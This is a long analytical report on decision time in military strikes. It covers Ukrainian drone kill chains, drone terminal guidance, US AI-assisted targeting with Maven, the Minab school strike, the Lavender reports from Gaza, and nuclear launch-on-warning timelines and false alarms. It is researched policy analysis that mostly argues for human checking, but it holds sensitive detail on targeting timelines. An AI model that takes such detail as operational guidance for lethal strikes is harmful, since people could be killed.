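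The new process therefore removes some approvals as well as the paperwork, and a more junior commander gives the one approval that remains. Andreasen writes that Ukrainian practice gives authority to the lowest level able to act, while higher headquarters can watch and step in. Euromaidan Press describes a top-heavy army whose junior officers fear punishment for going against a superior. Both accounts may be right, because brigades differ. A unit that installs Delta can still be slow if its officers feel they must ask permission.

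Andreasen also describes an exercise in Germany in which a platoon-sized Ukrainian group stopped an American armoured brigade. The American crews often saw parts of the fight, but their information did not move through the brigade fast enough for anyone to respond. This is one officer's account of one exercise, though it fits the other evidence that passing on information was the bottleneck.

Fewer approvals can mean fewer checks, and a higher headquarters might know about a friendly patrol that the local commander has missed. A shared map that shows friendly troops can partly replace that check. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a Ukrainian technology charity, told Kirichenko that tools like Delta have "dramatically reduced friendly fire", but she gave no numbers.

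Russia's delays had similar causes. Watling and Reynolds found that shortages of secure radios and trained staff had moved control of the guns to more senior officers, which slowed the kill chain. Borsari also cites slow analysis of intelligence and broken communications. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans write that Russian units had routinely completed strikes within minutes in the smaller Donbas battles of 2014 and 2015. The method worked on a short front full of sensors but broke down on a much longer one.

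None of the Ukrainian figures gives the commander's decision time separately. The nearest breakdown comes from five cases in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. *Unmanned Aerial Systems as a Catalyst for Artillery Kill Chain Compression* (Havlík, Mušinka and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Azerbaijani forces typically took 15 to 25 seconds to identify a target, 20 to 35 seconds to decide, and 30 to 50 seconds to hit it. Video can show when a target appears and when it explodes, but not when somebody decides, so the decision time relies heavily on the researchers' judgement. The study also includes only cases that ended in a confirmed hit, which leaves out strikes that took too long and failed.

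If Ukrainian commanders take a similar time, their approval takes at most about a fifth of a three-minute strike. Removing it would save about half a minute, whereas the Khartiia battalion saved 15 minutes or more with a person still deciding.

Speed also makes deception easier. In one of the five cases, the Azerbaijani side detected what seemed to be an air-defence launcher, attacked at once without a closer look, and wasted precision weapons on decoys. The accounts of Ukraine's faster strikes contain no figures for how often those strikes hit the wrong target. Andreasen suggests using exercises to measure the time from detection to a correct decision, which would be more useful than any figure in the table.

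### Moving and fixed targets

A moving target has to be struck quickly because it may soon be out of reach or out of sight. Two US Army officers, George Gurrola and Martayn Van de Wall, write for the Modern War Institute that Russian troops deliberately shorten the time they are visible by moving fast and in bad weather, and by hiding under nets and thermal blankets.

Suppose a truck travelling at 40 km/h is 4 km from a forest when a drone spots it. The truck will reach cover in six minutes. If sharing its position takes two minutes and an attack drone needs three to get there, the commander has one minute to decide. An attack drone already circling 1 km away, flying at 20 metres per second, would need only 50 seconds, which gives the commander about three minutes. With the old 20-minute process, the truck would have reached cover well before anyone fired.

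A howitzer might miss this truck even if the commander decided instantly. The truck travels more than 800 metres during the shell's 75-second flight, so an ordinary shell will land far behind it unless the crew predicts its route.

Following the target with a drone can extend the deadline. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans report that Russian Z-16 reconnaissance drones, which can fly for four hours, keep a target in view until a Lancet attack drone arrives. The Lancet can fly for only 40 minutes, and if it misses, the Z-16's operator calls for another strike. Watling and Reynolds report that Russian gunners can also correct their fire onto a moving target while a drone watches it. If the truck parks in the forest and a drone can still see it, the commander can take several more minutes to check what it is.

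A strike on a fixed target, such as a bridge or an ammunition depot, usually has no such deadline. Ukraine's Brigade 422 noticed fresh tyre tracks, used Vantor's images to find a depot in a former farm building, and attacked it with drones. The building would almost certainly still have been there after a few hours of review in Kyiv, so skipping that review would gain little. Former intelligence officials warn that skipping such reviews makes soldiers more likely to act on wrong information.

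Fast images are more valuable against vehicles, but even a 15-minute delay may be too long. A truck driving at 40 km/h covers 10 km in that time, and satellites can't follow it continuously. A fixed target can also have a deadline if the real target is only inside it for a short time. When a general visits a command post for an hour, the attacker has an hour to approve and carry out the strike.

Planning the flight and preparing the weapon for a long-range strike can take 30 minutes or several hours. If the crew asks for approval at the start and the commander answers before the weapon is ready, human approval adds no delay. The crew should still check for changes just before launch, because a civilian bus, for example, may have stopped beside the target in the meantime.

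### Drones that guide themselves in the last stretch

Some attack drones can steer themselves through the final seconds of flight, a feature sometimes called pixel lock. The pilot selects a vehicle or a point on the video, and software keeps the drone heading for it even if the radio link breaks up.

Jamming explains most of the demand for automated guidance in a drone's final approach. A jammer near the target affects the drone more strongly as it gets closer, so the link tends to fail when the pilot needs it most. Computer vision can then steer the drone to the target, but people still control the decision to kill. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk et al., 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri based partly on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, found that units use computer vision this way especially where jamming disrupts communications.

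Andreasen reports that experienced Ukrainian pilots often fly the final approach by hand because they destroy more targets that way than with the software, and that they use pixel lock when the link begins to fail. This suggests that skilled pilots react fast enough for the final approach. Fibre-optic drones, which emerged in 2024, send video and commands through a cable that radio jamming does not affect. The cable lets a person steer until impact, without making the drone any faster.

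A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 20 seconds to cover the last 400 metres. With a working link, a pilot has time to notice that the target is an ambulance and turn the drone away. Self-guidance therefore addresses the broken link, not a lack of time. It also reduces the pilot's workload, which matters when skilled pilots are scarce.

The operator approves an attack on one particular object before the software takes over. This is much narrower than permission to attack any tank in an area, and the drone is semi-autonomous under the US directive. But if the link fails, the operator can no longer withdraw the approval. In 20 seconds, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 30 metres, enough to reach a parked truck from a nearby house.

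Accurate guidance cannot correct an earlier mistake. If the coordinates are old or the identification is weak, the drone may fly perfectly to the wrong target. The software can also lock onto the wrong part of the picture, a mistake a skilled pilot would notice, and the drone may then hit something nobody chose.

That risk grows if the drone can search again for a target it has lost, which Andreasen lists among near-term needs. If it finds the same truck a second later, on the far side of a tree, it is still carrying out the pilot's decision, but if it picks a similar truck half a kilometre away, the software has selected a new target. A designer could limit the search to three seconds and 40 metres, slightly farther than a truck travelling at 40 km/h could go in that time, and make the drone break off the attack if it finds nothing.

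## Choosing targets and planning a campaign

Ukrainian strike crews mostly hunt targets that may be gone in minutes, but an air campaign usually starts from a list of fixed targets, such as runways, factories and headquarters, that staffs may have worked on for years. Yet the United States used an AI-enabled targeting system to help it strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its 2026 war on Iran, and one of the buildings it hit was a school.

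### The steps of a planned strike

Deliberate targeting means striking targets planned in advance, either at a set time or when a commander calls for the strike. Dynamic targeting means striking targets that appear during an operation, too late to be included in the plan. A bridge is normally a deliberate target, and a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel is a dynamic one.

Armed forces divide the work differently, but a planned strike generally goes through six steps:

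1. **Intelligence.** Analysts work out what a site does and record it in a database. A 2016 Pentagon manual defines a target by its function for the enemy, as Aftergood reported in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (2016). A front company that ships weapons to a terrorist network can be a target, while the network as a whole is the adversary.
2. **Validation.** Staff confirm that a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war. A separate process called vetting checks whether the intelligence is accurate. In the United States it is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
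3. **Estimate of civilian harm.** Specialists choose a weapon, model its effects and estimate how many civilians it could kill at the planned hour.
4. **Legal review.** A military lawyer advises on whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
5. **Approval.** A commander decides. If the estimate of civilian deaths is high, the decision goes to someone more senior.
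6. **Assignment.** Planners give the target to a particular aircraft, ship or battery.

A mistake in the first step can pass through all the others. If the database wrongly lists a building as a naval barracks, the lawyer will assess the strike as one on a barracks.

The US air-tasking cycle, which turns a commander's guidance into a day's flying orders, usually takes 72 to 96 hours. Staffs work on several days' orders at once, so they can issue one every day. A lawyer can spend six hours reviewing a difficult target without delaying the aircraft if the file arrives early in the cycle. If the review runs late, planners can usually move a fixed target to the next day's order.

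### What Maven speeds up

The main American targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications on one map. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that it replaces "eight or nine systems" that commanders used to consult separately. Maven can also propose which unit should strike a target and with which weapon. Since late 2024 it has included Anthropic's model Claude, which helps users list targets and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system can read damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

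In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reports that an American army corps using Maven in exercises needed about 20 people to match the output of a targeting staff of about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison overstates the software's benefit, because the larger staff was fighting a real war. But much of the old work was copying information between programs, which can be automated without reducing human judgment.

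Reviewing also became faster. A soldier told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Air Force Times cites other figures published that year, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts did so 84 percent of the time. The soldier was then spending less time checking a system that made more mistakes than people did, though newer models may do better.

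### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second, six companies and a military team built software to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Military operators then worked on simulated battle problems with and without the software.

The Air Force reported that the software gave recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Reading 6,000 solutions at ten seconds each would take a person almost 17 hours, so an operator would also need the software to discard most of them.

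The Air Force said the software's error rate was on a par with people's, but Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said in September 2025 that some of the AI's plans weren't fully viable. In the third experiment, human teams took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable, compared with 97 percent of the best software's plans. This compares the best program with typical human performance, so the average program may have a smaller lead.

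Saving 19 minutes could let a commander hit a launcher before it drives away, but it shortens a 72-hour planning cycle by less than half a percent. The experiments also tested how well software assigns weapons to targets, which is a different skill from recognizing that a supposed target is a school.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Stanley said in a sworn declaration, confirmed by Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, that AI had helped the military use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Klare notes that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

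One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. With 50 reviewers on duty at all times, each target could get 72 minutes of one reviewer's time.

| Period | Targets per day | One reviewer | 50 reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 s | 72 min |
| First 96 hours | 500 | about 3 min | 2.4 h |
| First 38 days | 342 | about 4 min | 3.5 h |

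The calculation omits several things that would shorten the review:

- **Shifts.** Keeping 50 people on duty around the clock takes about 210 people working 40 hours a week.
- **Separate specialists.** If an analyst, a civilian-harm specialist, a lawyer and a commander share the 72 minutes equally, each has 18.
- **Rejected targets.** If the staff turns down one candidate for every one it accepts, those 18 minutes become nine.

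It also assumes that every target needs the same attention, although a radar station in the desert may take five minutes and a building in a crowded town may take a day.

The largest omission is that staffs can review opening-day targets beforehand, which gives them more time for each. If the same 50 posts had worked on the list for three weeks, they could have given each of 1,000 targets about 25 hours. However, Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays a Washington Post report that staffs added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. A commander can still leave out late additions that nobody has had time to check.

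### Twenty seconds for each name

The reports of 20-second reviews of Lavender's output in Gaza come from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender rated residents by how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer used the 20 seconds mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The magazine's sources also said a sample check had found the system wrong about 10 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

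The Israeli army disputes this account. It calls Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and says analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues' doubts about the earliest reports, described above, also concern how long those reviews took.

Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working eight hours a day could finish in 23 days. The war had lasted six months when the investigation appeared, and the army could have checked who a person was long before it knew where that person would be on a given night.

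Finding the person can create a real deadline. According to *+972*, another program alerted officers when a marked man entered his home. They might then have had a few hours to strike, and would have needed a new estimate of who else was in the building. If officers decide whether a man is a target separately from whether to strike, they have ample time to check his identity, even if the decision to strike is urgent.

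### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of what the public knows comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike. The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Between 2013 and 2016 a fence separated it from the base, and satellite images later showed a sports field and brightly painted walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it a military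 target, and officers at US Central Command used that data to create the strike coordinates.

At least two warnings failed to stop the strike. In 2019, an analyst noticed that the building seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a tool not linked to the main target database. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry, according to The Decoder. Before the war, senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date, as Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. It remains unclear whether anyone carried out the optional vetting.

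The role of AI is more disputed. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026) makes the strongest case for this view in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Albergotti argues that the base was a deliberate target, probably on a list people had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti adds that AI might have prevented the mistake by comparing old and new satellite images or finding the school online.

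A Bloomberg investigation in September attributed a larger role to AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that officials involved in the internal review named overreliance on AI as one of several causes, a much weaker claim than the headline makes. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, but it later added a feature that re-checks the intelligence behind a target. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had also shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.

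EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. This doesn't necessarily contradict the officials who blamed people, because software that reads a wrong label can recommend the wrong building. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify existing failures. The public evidence supports a human failure to maintain and check the data, made worse by haste and perhaps by misplaced trust in Maven, but not the claim that a machine chose the school and fired on its own.

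The investigators submitted their report in April. In October, IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) reported a plan to withhold it until after the midterm elections, and Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* said on 26 November that it was still unreleased. The report could settle whether Maven put the school on the strike list, who dismissed the alerts and how long anyone looked at the target.

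Lack of time is a poor explanation for the failure. The database had been wrong for about a decade. Spending ten minutes checking each of 1,000 targets against a recent image and an online map would take 167 hours of work. Twenty analysts could finish that in a little over eight hours, well within the final review period that Albergotti describes. More time would have helped only if the analysts had looked outside the database, because rereading the wrong entry would not have revealed the school.

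A slower war can produce the same kind of mistake. In 1999, outdated maps led the CIA to identify the wrong building in Belgrade as a target, and the US military struck the Chinese embassy, killing three people. Military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site.

### Whether a campaign needs this speed

Commanders have good reason to strike many targets quickly, because hitting air defences, launchers and command posts together gives the enemy less chance to hide equipment or fire back. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, says AI helps leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Klare writes that US military officials also see Maven's speed in choosing new targets as a way to keep Iran from rebuilding its forces.

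Surprise depends on many strikes arriving together, but a staff can choose the targets slowly beforehand. Secrecy makes this harder, because a commander who fears a leak will let fewer people see the target list. That is a reason to give reviewers access early, and a small team with security clearance can still check the buildings most likely to contain civilians.

Mobile launchers are a better argument for speed. According to Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), Iraqi crews in the 1991 Gulf War fired Scud missiles and drove away before American aircraft could hit them. The main problem was finding the launchers, not slow approval. Aircrews saw 42 launches but located the launcher well enough to drop a weapon only eight times. Software that searches images faster could have helped them, with a person still approving the strike.

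An enemy's recovery usually takes longer than a review. Rebuilding a factory takes months. Engineers can fill a runway crater within hours, but a commander who wants to bomb the runway again already knows what it is. How much the pace in Iran achieved is also uncertain. Cooper testified that Iran could not rebuild its arms industry for years, but Raw Story's *War leader's rosy Iran testimony just got undercut* relays US intelligence assessments that it is rebuilding much faster.

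Speed also multiplies errors. If 1 percent of targets are wrong, a force that strikes 1,000 targets a day hits ten wrong ones. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence at Minab showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires. A shortage of time can limit which precautions are feasible, but an attacker who picks the starting date has created much of that shortage.

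A commander could therefore strike launchers and air defences first, and wait to strike fixed targets near civilians until someone has checked them. At Minab, boats might have left the naval base during the wait, but its buildings would have remained.

Software could greatly reduce the work of this check by comparing every target with current maps and images. If it flagged 50 of 1,000 targets and each took an analyst an hour to review, five analysts could finish in ten hours. The software could also suspend a doubtful target without a person's approval, since a false alarm would usually just cause a delay. Adding a target by mistake could kill people, so additions should still need a person's approval.

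### The new targeting doctrine

The Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reported on 25 June that the doctrine foresees AI systems starting actions while people monitor them. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, takes this to mean that commanders will supervise strikes and veto them, sometimes within seconds, instead of approving each one. That may be right, but only the 2018 edition of the doctrine is public, and "actions" could also include redirecting a satellite or drafting a list.

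If the doctrine does apply this to strikes, it will change what happens when reviewers fall behind. Suppose 1,000 targets arrive in a day and a proper check takes two hours. Fifty reviewers on duty at all times can check 600. The other 400 strikes wait if each one needs approval, but go ahead unchecked if reviewers can only veto. That may be acceptable against incoming missiles, where waiting means being hit, but fixed targets would be struck unchecked simply because there were too few reviewers.

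Hegseth has told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI is not making lethal decisions. CNN notes that the law makes commanders responsible for those decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the kill chain they may use AI. Directive 3000.09 leaves a similar gap because its reviews cover weapons, while Maven mainly recommends targets.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission took up this problem at its congressional hearing of 16 September 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). It asked witnesses about decision-support software as well as autonomous weapons. The doubts about human approval that Oliverio reported came from five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. Nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir was on the witness list, and the commission cannot write legislation.

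## Nuclear retaliation on warning of an attack

Military staffs can usually review a planned strike over hours or days, but a US president who learns that Russian missiles are on their way may have less than ten minutes to decide whether to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons in return. Launch on warning means launching nuclear missiles after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. US officials often call this "launch under attack", a term the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined identically during the Cold War, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents.

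Only the president can order a US nuclear launch. Advisers can argue against the order, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule it, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

### From the Russian launch to the American one

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes, minute by minute, what would happen if Russia fired land-based missiles at the United States. Bruce Blair had served as a launch officer for Minuteman, the American ICBM based in underground silos.

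| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that North America is under attack |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
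| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight, and the warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president receives updates and deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president states a choice and proves their identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room sends the order |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order, then target and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | The silo missiles leave over five minutes |
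| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

The president has to decide by about minute 17 whether to launch missiles that nobody can call back. The missiles have to be gone by minute 27, and the steps after the decision take about ten minutes: about three to confirm the president's identity and send the order, two for the crews to act, and five for the missiles to leave.

Only the silo missiles have to meet this deadline. In Blair's account, American submarines start firing at minutes 35 to 40, after Russian warheads have begun to land, and bombers attack 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch.

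### Two minutes or ten

Estimates of how long the president would have to decide differ widely. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two to three minutes at best, while the Congressional Research Service reports that analysts estimate less than ten. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, expected three to seven minutes, according to a memoir by Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary.

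The estimates probably differ because they are measured from different starting points. The Congressional Research Service counts the time to absorb the information, review the options and decide. In Blair's timeline, that takes eight minutes, from the start of the briefing at minute 9 to the choice at minute 17. Lewis excludes the time spent establishing that the attack is real. If radar confirmation comes as late as minute 15, the president in Blair's timeline has two minutes left. Both figures can be right, but the longer one includes time when the president doesn't yet know whether there is an attack.

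Estimates of the time needed to carry out the order also differ. The National Security Archive describes an early analysis by the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas that allowed 11 minutes for launch crews to process the order and 4 for decoding and transmission. Blair considered this estimate mistaken and said launching a Minuteman took three minutes at most. If carrying out the order took 15 minutes instead of the 10 in Blair's timeline, the president's time to deliberate would fall from seven minutes to two.

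More advisers would not necessarily help. Blair writes that about a dozen senior officials are supposed to join the conference, but that in both exercises and real alerts some fail to get on the line in time. Those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

### A submarine close to shore

A missile from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in 15 minutes, half the time a missile from Russia would take. If carrying out the order still takes ten minutes, the president has to decide by minute 5. In Blair's timeline, the president hears of the attack between minutes 4 and 9, which leaves at most one minute to decide and usually no time at all.

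The Pentagon telephoned William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, with a false alarm about a submarine missile fired off Oregon. Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*.

The silos are far inland, however, so a submarine close to shore threatens Washington more directly than it threatens the missiles. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), identifies an attack on the national leadership by cruise missile or hypersonic glide vehicle as the most worrying threat to decision time. Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines would probably reach their targets undetected. Extra warning of such an attack would help mainly by giving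 the president time to escape.

### Russia and China

The Soviet Union faced short flight times too. According to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, Soviet radars and satellites in the early 1980s could give 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an American attack, but the Pershing II missiles the United States was about to deploy in Europe could hit the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes. If the Soviet launch process had taken ten minutes, like the American one, Soviet leaders could not have launched threatened missiles in time even if they had decided instantly.

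Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, reports that the Soviet Union first demonstrated a launch on warning in 1982 and had practised doing so with large forces by 1988. Russia has probably kept this option. The National Security Archive says that President Putin's public remarks in October 2018 strongly suggest a policy of striking back on warning.

Some of Russia's missiles travel on trucks, which gives its leaders another choice. According to Ford, Western analysts believed that Soviet mobile launchers would scatter on warning and prepare to fire only once they were in the field. Scattering protects the missiles, and the crews can drive back if the alarm is false.

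China appears to be building a similar capability. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel ICBMs, very likely for an "early warning counterstrike" (Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025)). The Federation of American Scientists, which watches the silo fields in commercial satellite images, is more cautious because it has not yet found enough evidence of its own.

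According to the same Pentagon report, cited by Erickson (2025), China's satellites can detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Suppose the alert comes four minutes after launch and China needs ten minutes to carry out an order. If the missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, China's leaders would have 16 minutes to confirm the attack and decide how to respond. If the missiles take 15 minutes, they would have one minute.

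CSIS notes that launch on warning could be consistent with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. But a launch on a false alarm would break that promise, even if Chinese leaders believed they were under attack.

### What creates the deadline

Silo missiles create a launch deadline because they sit in fixed locations that an enemy knows. Bombers can take off and return. Submarines on patrol are hard to find, and Chambers and colleagues saw no credible threat to American ones in 2019. The president's order also has a deadline, because an attack could kill the president or cut communications before the order goes out.

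A country that must launch these missiles now or lose them may therefore still be able to retaliate later. It would lose that ability only if the attack also destroyed its submarines at sea or left no one able to give them a valid order.

Even the first claim may be only partly true. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu et al., 2023) cites simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of silo missiles would probably survive a first strike. Such results depend heavily on the number and accuracy of the attacker's warheads. The United States has about 400 silo missiles. If each attacking warhead has a 60 percent chance of destroying its silo, about 160 missiles survive an attack with one warhead per silo, and about 64 survive an attack with two.

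The United States could still retaliate even if none of its land-based missiles survived an attack. A single American missile submarine carries about 20 missiles, each of which can hold several warheads.

The best argument that waiting could prevent any retaliation is that an attack might cut communications, leaving surviving submarines unable to receive orders. Ford makes this point in proposing a way to resolve the long dispute over launch on warning. He would keep the missiles ready to launch but invest in missile defence and in communications that can survive an attack, so that leaders feel able to wait.

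### The study Congress ordered

The IDA report is the study Congress requested in 2018 on ways to give the president more time to decide. Chambers and colleagues reviewed official documents and interviewed 33 experts, including retired heads of Strategic Command. They tested their ideas in a workshop and then in two table-top exercises, in which participants talk through a scenario. They judged each idea by how far it relieved time pressure, how it affected other policy goals, and whether it was affordable and feasible. They acknowledge that many of their conclusions are subjective and that further research should involve more former senior political leaders, whose limited involvement is a significant gap in a study of how political leaders decide.

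The study describes three cases in which a president might want to use nuclear weapons quickly:

| Purpose | Source of the time pressure | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Restore deterrence after an enemy's nuclear strike, probably in a regional war | The enemy may strike again, the battle may worsen or allies may waver | Hours or a few days, with no fixed deadline |
| Destroy enemy nuclear weapons before their use | The enemy may fire or hide them | Minutes or hours with clear warning, otherwise uncertain |
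| Use American weapons before an attack destroys them | Warheads are already on their way | Minutes |

Chambers and colleagues consider the first case the most likely and the third the least likely but most dangerous. A communications system and rehearsals built around the third case may therefore prepare a president badly for the first, in which there is time to consult allies and ask for new plans.

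Better sensors would add little time in the third case. Satellites already detect a launch within a minute, so even perfect detection would gain only seconds or minutes. Signs that an enemy is preparing to attack could help much more, because officials could start discussing their options before any launch. The study found that the close watch the United States kept on Soviet nuclear forces had declined since the Cold War.

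Practice is the easiest improvement to make. Most people likely to advise a president on nuclear use have had little exposure to the process. If the president spends two of seven minutes learning what the options mean, more than a quarter of the time is gone. Chambers and colleagues recommend regular exercises for senior advisers, with a former elected official standing in if the president is too busy. They also suggest a handbook prepared before any crisis, better displays and more robust communications.

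The United States could also reduce what it would lose by waiting. It could plan to send more submarines to sea in a crisis, keep open the possibility of mobile ICBMs, or develop non-nuclear weapons that can destroy some of the same targets.

Chambers and colleagues oppose giving up prompt launch. They argue that an enemy has less reason to attack silos that might be empty by the time its warheads arrive, and cannot be sure that a president with minutes to decide will not launch. They also oppose "de-alerting", which means physically changing missiles so that they take hours or days to prepare for launch. In a crisis, they argue, both sides might race to ready their missiles again, and the side that was ahead would have a reason to strike first. Launch crews might also lose their skills.

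### What critics reply

Critics object that the threat to launch on warning, though useful for deterrence, becomes dangerous when the warning is false. In 1979 Odom advised cancelling the launch-under-attack option because the warning systems were not good enough and the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". Paul Nitze, usually a hawk on Soviet matters, had earlier said that launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" during an intense crisis.

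If submarines can still retaliate, the formula for weighing delay against a mistake supports waiting for strong evidence. Suppose a mistaken launch, which would start a nuclear war, is ten times as bad as losing the silo missiles. The president should then be more than 91 percent sure that the attack is real before launching.

An alarm may not justify that much confidence. Suppose a surprise attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and a false alarm reaches the president once a century. Only about 1 percent of the alarms that reach the president would then be real. If a crisis raised the yearly chance of attack to 1 in 100, about half would be real. Nobody knows the true rates, but these examples show how an alarm can be a poor reason to launch even when the warning system very rarely gives false ones.

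The IDA study argues that a president can always wait, and that launching at once would rarely make sense. Falcone and colleagues respond that having that option creates pressure to use it. They favour "decide under attack", an idea from the retired admiral James Winnefeld. The president could order a delayed strike during the warning and cancel it if the alarm proved false. If the attack was real and killed the president, the order would stand.

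Under this proposal, missiles always stay ready, so there is no race to make them ready again. Its weakness is that the strike order takes effect unless someone cancels it, and the cancellation might not get through. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could make several systems show a convincing fake attack and then disrupt communications. A safer version would require evidence of nuclear explosions before the strike could go ahead, but the silo missiles destroyed in the meantime could not be used.

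### How people caught the false alarms

The best-known false alarms had different causes, and different checks exposed them:

| Date | What went wrong | What exposed the error | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Software simulating a Soviet attack fed the live displays at NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command | Satellites and other sensors showed no launches | About 6 min |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty computer chip put twos in place of zeros in the count of incoming missiles | Sensors showed no launches | Unclear |
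| 26 September 1983 | Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on high clouds for American launches | The duty officer doubted the report, and radars later showed nothing | About 5 min to judge, longer to confirm |
| 25 January 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket looked like a submarine missile on Russian radar | Its path led away from Russia | Within about 10 min |

In November 1979 the US military responded to a warning of attack by launching ten fighters and the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Checking the warning took six minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015). A check that long would end well before Blair's minute 17, but too late for a missile launched from a submarine close to shore.

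Gates's memoir links this alarm to a call that woke Brzezinski at three in the morning. Odom reported 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200, and called again to say it was a false alarm one minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter. The hour and the 2,200 missiles fit the alarm of 3 June 1980 at least as well, since that alarm came in the early morning and put twos in the displayed missile count. Nobody had to ask the president for a decision in either alarm.

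The June fault returned three days later. According to a memo in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), some bomber crews started their engines again, but officers did not escalate the alarm to a threat conference. Engineers could not make the suspect 46-cent chip fail again in tests. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter to expect further false alerts from other faults and to rely on the people who read the data.

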